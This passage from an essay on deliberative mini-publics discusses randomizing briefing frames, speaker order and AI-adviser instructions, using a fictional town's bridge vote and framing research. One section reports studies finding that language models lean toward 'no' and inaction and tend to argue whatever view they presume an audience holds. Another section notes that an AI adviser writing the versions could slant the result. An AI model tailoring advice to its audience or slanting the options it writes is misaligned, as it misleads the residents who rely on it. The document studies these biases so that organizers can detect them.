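Organizers can also compare the advocates' influence with that of ordinary deliberation, as *DeliberationBench* does for chatbots. The deliberative polls it uses had brought supporters of opposing parties closer together, but the researchers found no evidence that their 4,088 chatbot conversations did. Two equally persuasive advocates could also fail to bring members closer together, if each won over those already inclined to agree with it. Average effects would not show this, so organizers should also report how far apart the two camps were before and after the debate.

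## Randomizing framing, order and adviser across participants

Even two well-matched advocates have to speak in some order, and somebody has to choose the words that describe the bridge. If every member hears the same order and the same words, organizers can't tell how much either influenced the vote. They could instead vary both by lot, as survey researchers have long done to find out whether the wording of a question matters. For a mini-public, the procedure has four steps:

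1. Write several versions of the briefing, the running order or the adviser's instructions, all with the same basic facts.
2. Assign the versions to members by lot.
3. Compare the votes of members who received different versions.
4. Pool all the votes into one result.

Comparing responses across versions can show that the wording affected members. Pooling the responses is meant to cancel that effect, but it does so only if the versions happen to push members equally in opposite directions.

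### What pooling removes and what it leaves

A simple model separates the parts of a pooled result:

Average answer = considered view + common slant + average frame effect + chance error

The considered view is what members would conclude after fair information and discussion. The common slant is the slant that reaches every member, whichever version they see. The average frame effect is the further shift caused by the particular versions, weighted by how many members received each. Chance error arises because a different draw of residents would have voted somewhat differently.

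Suppose 48 percent of Aldermouth's members would support closing the bridge to cars if they had fair information. Half of them read that closure would give the bridge back to people, which raises support by 6 points. The other half read that it would cut a road link, which lowers support by 2. Both versions omit the ambulance delay, which raises support by 3 points in both groups.

Leaving chance aside, 57 percent of the first half vote for closure (48 + 3 + 6), as do 49 percent of the second (48 + 3 − 2). The pooled result is 53 percent, which is 5 points too high, so closure wins a vote it should have lost. Organizers can tell from the 8-point gap between the halves that framing matters, but they can't tell that the unslanted answer is 48, because other combinations of unslanted support and slant would have produced the same votes.

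| Considered view | Common slant | Effect of "back to people" | Effect of "cut a road link" | Votes for closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | +3 | +6 | −2 | 57% and 49% |
| 53% | 0 | +4 | −4 | 57% and 49% |
| 58% | −4 | +3 | −5 | 57% and 49% |

Recruiting more members doesn't help, since it reduces only the chance error. With 10,000 members, organizers would know precisely that the pooled figure was 53 percent but still couldn't tell which row of the table applied.

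The model also assumes that the effects simply add together. But the phrase "giving the bridge back to people" might be more persuasive when the text doesn't mention ambulances, because readers then see no opposing consideration.

### Speaking order is easier to balance than wording

Two speakers can appear in only two orders, so organizers can use both. If speaking last gives either side a 3-point advantage, half the groups shift 3 points toward closure and the other half shift 3 points toward repair. These shifts average to zero, so the organizers don't need to know the size of the advantage.

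Some American states vary the order of candidates' names on ballots. Ohio, for example, rotates it from precinct to precinct. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied 118 races from the state's 1992 elections and found order effects in nearly half of them. The candidate listed first almost always benefited, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Rotation spreads this advantage among the candidates, whereas an alphabetical list would give it to the same people every time.

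The balance is less exact if one side gains more from the better position. Suppose the closure advocate has a brilliant closing statement and gains 5 points by speaking last, while the repair advocate gains only 1. Averaged across the two orders, closure still has a 2-point advantage. Organizers can't easily predict such effects. The Finnish experiment found no systematic effect of expert order, while AI judges mostly favoured the second speaker. Rotating the order is therefore a simple precaution, though it requires several sessions because a single plenary can have only one order.

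Frames have no such complete set. Nobody can list every way to describe a bridge, so organizers have to pick a few.

### Whoever writes the versions sets the average

Suppose Aldermouth adds a third version of the briefing, which opens with the £9 million saving and pushes members 5 points toward closure. If each version goes to a third of the members, the average frame effect rises from 2 points to 3. The result changes even though all three openings are accurate and nobody has tampered with the lottery.

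Organizers could try to correct this by showing the versions to unequal shares of the members. With the original two versions, giving "cut a road link" to three quarters of the members and "back to people" to the rest would bring the average frame effect to zero. But organizers could work out those shares only if they already knew how far each version pushes people from the unslanted answer, which they can't learn from the experiment.

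An AI adviser that writes the versions can therefore influence the pooled result even if it doesn't control which participants see which version. Suppose it offers 20 descriptions of the plan, of which 15 push participants 4 points toward closure and five push them 4 points toward repair. The average push is 2 points toward closure. Drawing a few descriptions at random doesn't remove this slant, because a random draw has, on average, the same slant as the full set.

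Two versions that lean the same way are worse, because they also hide the bias when the groups are compared. If one pushes answers 6 points toward closure and the other 5, the groups differ by only 1 point, which makes the bias look small. Including the effect of the missing ambulances, the pooled result is 8.5 points too high. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since a model asked for two neutral descriptions may easily write the same description twice in different words.

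It would be safer to have the shopkeepers write one version and the cyclists another, because the two versions are at least likely to sway readers in opposite directions. One will probably sway them more than the other, so the average will still favour one side.

Organizers can detect part of the slant that all the groups share if they withhold a possible source of it, such as the AI adviser, from some groups. They still can't detect slant from anything that every group receives, such as a briefing based on the old foundation survey.

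Assigning different AI models to different groups works the same way. If three models pushed their groups 5, 4 and 3 points toward closure, the groups would differ by at most 2 points, but the pooled result would be off by 4. For the same reason, swapping advocates between sides did not remove the models' shared leaning.

### Members tell each other what they read

The easiest way to randomize is to assign versions person by person. But members then discuss the issue together, so by the end of the afternoon those who read "back to people" have heard about the road link, and vice versa. Suppose the two frames now influence everyone equally, by their average of 2 points. With the common slant of 3 points, both halves vote 53 percent for closure. The organizers see no gap and conclude that the framing was harmless, although the pooled result is still 5 points too high.

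Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested how discussion changes the effect of a frame. They recruited 261 people, mostly students, shortly before the United States Senate debated the McCain–Feingold bill on campaign finance. Some participants read one of two versions of an article about the bill. Both reported that supporters wanted to limit the influence of special interests and that opponents feared for free speech. The versions differed only in the headline and one quotation, which stressed either free speech or special interests.

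Some readers then answered a questionnaire immediately. Others first talked in groups of about four. Each person took a turn giving an opinion, and then the group had up to six minutes of open discussion. In some groups everyone had read the same version, and in others half had read each version. A control group of 49 people neither read nor talked. The figures show average support for the bill on a seven-point scale.

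| Condition | Read the free-speech version | Read the special-interests version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 4.53 | 5.28 | 0.75 |
| Discussion, everyone read the same version | 4.57 | 5.24 | 0.67 |
| Discussion, half read each version | 4.66 | 4.81 | 0.15 |

The control group averaged 4.52. The frame's effect barely changed when participants talked with people who had read the same article, but nearly disappeared when they talked in a mixed group. Druckman and Nelson had expected like-minded groups to strengthen the frame's effect, but found no sign of this.

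A board that checked these articles for balance would probably have passed both, since each gave the main argument on both sides. A quiz on the facts might not have revealed the influence either, because the frame changed people's opinions of the bill mostly by changing how important they thought free speech and special interests were, rather than what they believed the bill would do.

The finding about mixed groups is uncertain. Each condition had only 32 to 40 people, and the drop in the frame's effect from 0.67 to 0.15 could be due to chance. The researchers also tested the differences as if everyone had answered independently, although people who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers. Even if the two frames produced no gap within mixed groups, they may still have influenced people, because everyone could have been exposed to both. A comparison with the control group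 is more useful for checking this, and the mixed groups' average of 4.73 was not clearly different from the control group's 4.52.

If organizers want to compare votes after discussion, they should therefore assign versions to whole groups, although this reduces what they can learn from a given number of people. If each group has *m* people and the correlation between members' final opinions is *r*, a sample of *n* people provides as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent people. For 300 people in 30 groups of ten, that is about 158 independent people if the correlation is 0.1, and about 81 if it is 0.3.

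With 15 groups for each version, Aldermouth would have the equivalent of 79 independent people per version. The margin of error on the difference would be more than 15 points, so the 8-point gap in the example could easily be due to chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of that size, organizers would need about 115 groups of ten for each version. Scores on a 100-point scale, adjusted for each person's starting opinion, would be more sensitive than votes, but an experiment with 30 groups would still be small.

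Groups also mix at lunch and in plenary sessions, so a strict design would assign versions to entire events, as Nesta did when it ran half of its workshops without the expert, but most towns can afford only one event.

### One frame each, or both for everyone

If mixed conversation weakens a frame, organizers might do better to give everyone both frames from the start. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested this in surveys, reported in 2004, that asked whether a hate group should have the right to hold a rally. About 85 percent of people said yes when the question stressed free speech, compared with about 45 percent when it stressed the risk of violence. Druckman and Nelson report that the effect disappeared among people who received both frames, and their opinions returned to where they would have been without either. Sniderman and Theriault argued that people who hear both sides can choose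 the one that fits their own values.

In 2004 Druckman also studied problems in which the two frames describe the same outcomes, such as a programme described as giving 95 percent employment or 5 percent unemployment. Discussion among people who had seen different frames greatly reduced the framing effect here too, as did reading the other frame.

Dennis Chong and Druckman showed in 2007 that whether opposing frames cancel out depends on their strength. They ran experiments on limits to urban growth and on an extremist group's right to rally, using arguments that other people had rated as strong or weak. Opposing frames of similar strength roughly cancelled out, but a strong frame beat a weak one even when the weak one was repeated.

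An adviser that writes both frames could therefore give residents a strong case for closure and a weak one for repair. Randomizing which frame each resident sees doesn't prevent this, because the weak frame would still sway its readers less. Showing everyone both frames, unlike randomizing, gives each resident a chance to notice that one is weak.

The campaign finance experiment allows a rough comparison between the two approaches. If organizers had given each person one article and pooled the answers without discussion, the average would have been about 4.9, because the special-interests frame raised support and the free-speech frame hardly changed it. That is 0.4 above the control group, while the mixed groups were 0.2 above it. Both differences could be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that hearing both frames works better. The experiment does show that opposing frames can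 differ in strength, whereas pooling relies on them being equally strong. The control group hadn't read about the bill, so its average reflected uninformed rather than considered opinion.

How much this matters depends on how strong framing effects are. *Real, but Limited*, in which Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing, found that frames have an effect, but a limited one. Druckman and Nelson found that framing effects tend to fade quickly. A frame that members see on Saturday morning may have little direct effect on a vote several weeks later, unless it has shaped the discussion in between.

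Fading is a problem for assemblies that meet over several months. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported that opposing messages neutralized each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. If Aldermouth's members read about the road link in March and about giving the bridge back to people in May, they haven't received balanced information by the June vote. Presenting both frames on the same day would help, as would reminding members of both before the vote.

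On this evidence, showing everyone both frames is usually better for members than giving each person one at random. Organizers can still randomize which frame each group reads first. Neither approach removes a slant that both frames share, such as leaving out the same fact.

### Language models also react to wording

An AI adviser's advice can also change with the wording of the question. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people and language models on realistic moral dilemmas. Unlike people, most of the models were biased toward answering "no" however the question was worded. An adviser with this bias might oppose closure when a resident asks "Should we close the bridge to cars?" and support it when her neighbour asks "Should we keep the bridge open to cars?"

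Randomization is well suited to this fault. If half the residents put the question one way and half the other, the preference for "no" pushes them in opposite directions and should roughly cancel. But the researchers also found that the models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did. That preference stays the same in both wordings, so randomizing them would not average it out. In Aldermouth, it might appear as a steady leaning toward postponing any decision.

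Before studying models' leanings, Carro and colleagues screened out questions that drew changeable answers. They put each of 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models five times, then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its usual position. This removed 155 of the 300. Because one model's change was enough to exclude a question, the average share of questions on which a single model changed its position was lower, somewhere between 13 and 52 percent.

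Every model had a stable leaning on the remaining 145 questions, so consistency should not be treated as fairness. An organizer who tested an adviser with several wordings and got the same answer each time would have ruled out sensitivity to wording, but the answer might still be slanted.

A description of the audience can also change what a model argues. Carro and colleagues told each model about the judge it would have to persuade, inventing a judge who would disagree with it, and then let it choose which position to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's presumed view over their own. So if Aldermouth's organizers mention in the adviser's instructions that most residents drive, they may tilt its answers toward drivers. If the instructions for every version include that sentence, comparing the versions won't reveal the tilt.

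Some reports probably exaggerate how much models' answers change with the wording of a prompt. Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models in 2025 and found that much of the apparent sensitivity on standard benchmarks came from rigid scoring, which marked right answers as wrong when the model phrased them differently. This finding may not apply to policy questions because, unlike most questions on those benchmarks, they don't have correct answers.

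Organizers could test the adviser beforehand on 50 likely questions, each worded five ways, using both "close" and "keep open" among the wordings. If its advice on a question changes with the wording, the opposed board could write one answer to give all participants. Even if the advice stays the same, the board would still need to judge whether it is fair.

### If no neutral wording exists

The averaging model assumes that members have a considered view, which frames push up or down, but they may not have one. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but 22 percent did when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying. It isn't obvious that either figure, or any figure between them,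 reflects what those people really wanted. If members have no considered view, it makes no sense to say that Aldermouth's result is 5 points off.

One reply is to define the considered view as what members would conclude after weighing every serious way of describing the issue. Organizers can approximate this by showing members several frames and letting them argue. But someone still has to decide which frames are serious, which reopens the dispute over which positions count as sides.

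A more modest reply is to compare the results under each frame and report them as a range. If support for closure is 57 percent under one frame and 49 percent under the other, organizers should tell the council that the majority depends on the description. If the figures are 67 and 59, closure has a majority under both frames, and the council can be more confident. This use of randomization doesn't require a frame-free preference, but it covers only the frames that organizers tried, and a slant shared by both frames could have raised both figures.

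### Equal information and consent

Members of a mini-public might reasonably expect to receive the same information as everyone else. Whether randomization breaks this expectation depends on what varies. Changing the order of speeches doesn't change their content. Neither does replacing "the bridge stays open to buses" with "the bridge closes to everything except buses", provided the rest of the text explains the plan. But a version that stresses the saving doesn't give people the same help as one that stresses the ambulances. If organizers already know that one version omits something important, they can't justify using it by saying that participants were assigned to it at random.

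Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assign treatments at random. They usually defend this by arguing that nobody yet knows which treatment is better and that patients have agreed to take part. Aldermouth could follow the same rule. Every version would contain the costs, the ambulance times and the other facts that the opposed board considers essential. Only the parts on which reasonable editors disagree would vary.

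Experimenters sometimes hide what they are doing. Druckman and Nelson invited people to a study about learning from the news and made the articles look as if they came from the *New York Times* website, then explained the experiment afterwards. That may be acceptable when no decision depends on the answers. A town that acts on the vote should tell members in advance that versions differ and that they will see the others before voting. Knowing this may make members more wary of the wording, which would improve the vote even though it would weaken the experiment.

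Organizers can meet both aims through timing. Each member reads one randomly assigned version alone and answers a confidential questionnaire before anybody talks. The 300 answers are then independent, so grouping doesn't widen the margin of error on the difference, which falls to about 11 points. Every member then receives all the versions, discusses them in a group, and casts a final vote with the same information as everyone else. The early questionnaire can't show whether a frame's effect lasts through discussion, but organizers could check whether members who started with different versions still vote differently at the end.

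Members who refuse to take part in the lottery could receive all the versions at once. If many refuse, the people who remain in the comparison may no longer be representative of the town.

### Right on average, wrong for each member

Even when the effects of framing cancel exactly, the process can still be poor. Suppose one frame pushes half the members 6 points toward closure, the other pushes the rest 6 points toward repair, and there is no common slant. The pooled vote is exactly right, but every member has received biased advice, and some have voted against the plan they would otherwise have preferred. A shopkeeper who supported closure after reading only about giving the bridge back to people has reason to complain when she learns about the road link, even if the total is accurate.

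The average frame effect can also hide who changed their minds. Druckman and Nelson argue that a new frame should have less influence on people who already have an opinion, as people who habitually evaluate things tend to. An average shift of 2 points might therefore come mostly from residents who had never thought about the bridge. If the event is large enough, organizers could check this by reporting the difference between versions separately for members who began with a firm view and members who didn't.

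These individual errors matter because members of a mini-public have to defend their verdict to neighbours, and a member who heard only one side can't do this well. Someone who cares only about the council's decision might still accept the errors, since elections also produce sensible results from many poorly informed votes if the mistakes cancel out.

A citizens' assembly also produces reasons, which can't be averaged. Suppose 15 groups write that Aldermouth should reclaim its riverside and another 15 write that it must protect a road link. Someone has to combine the two texts, and if an AI adviser does it, the adviser ends up choosing the frame. The groups could instead exchange drafts and vote on the final wording themselves, with each rejected draft printed beside the adopted one.
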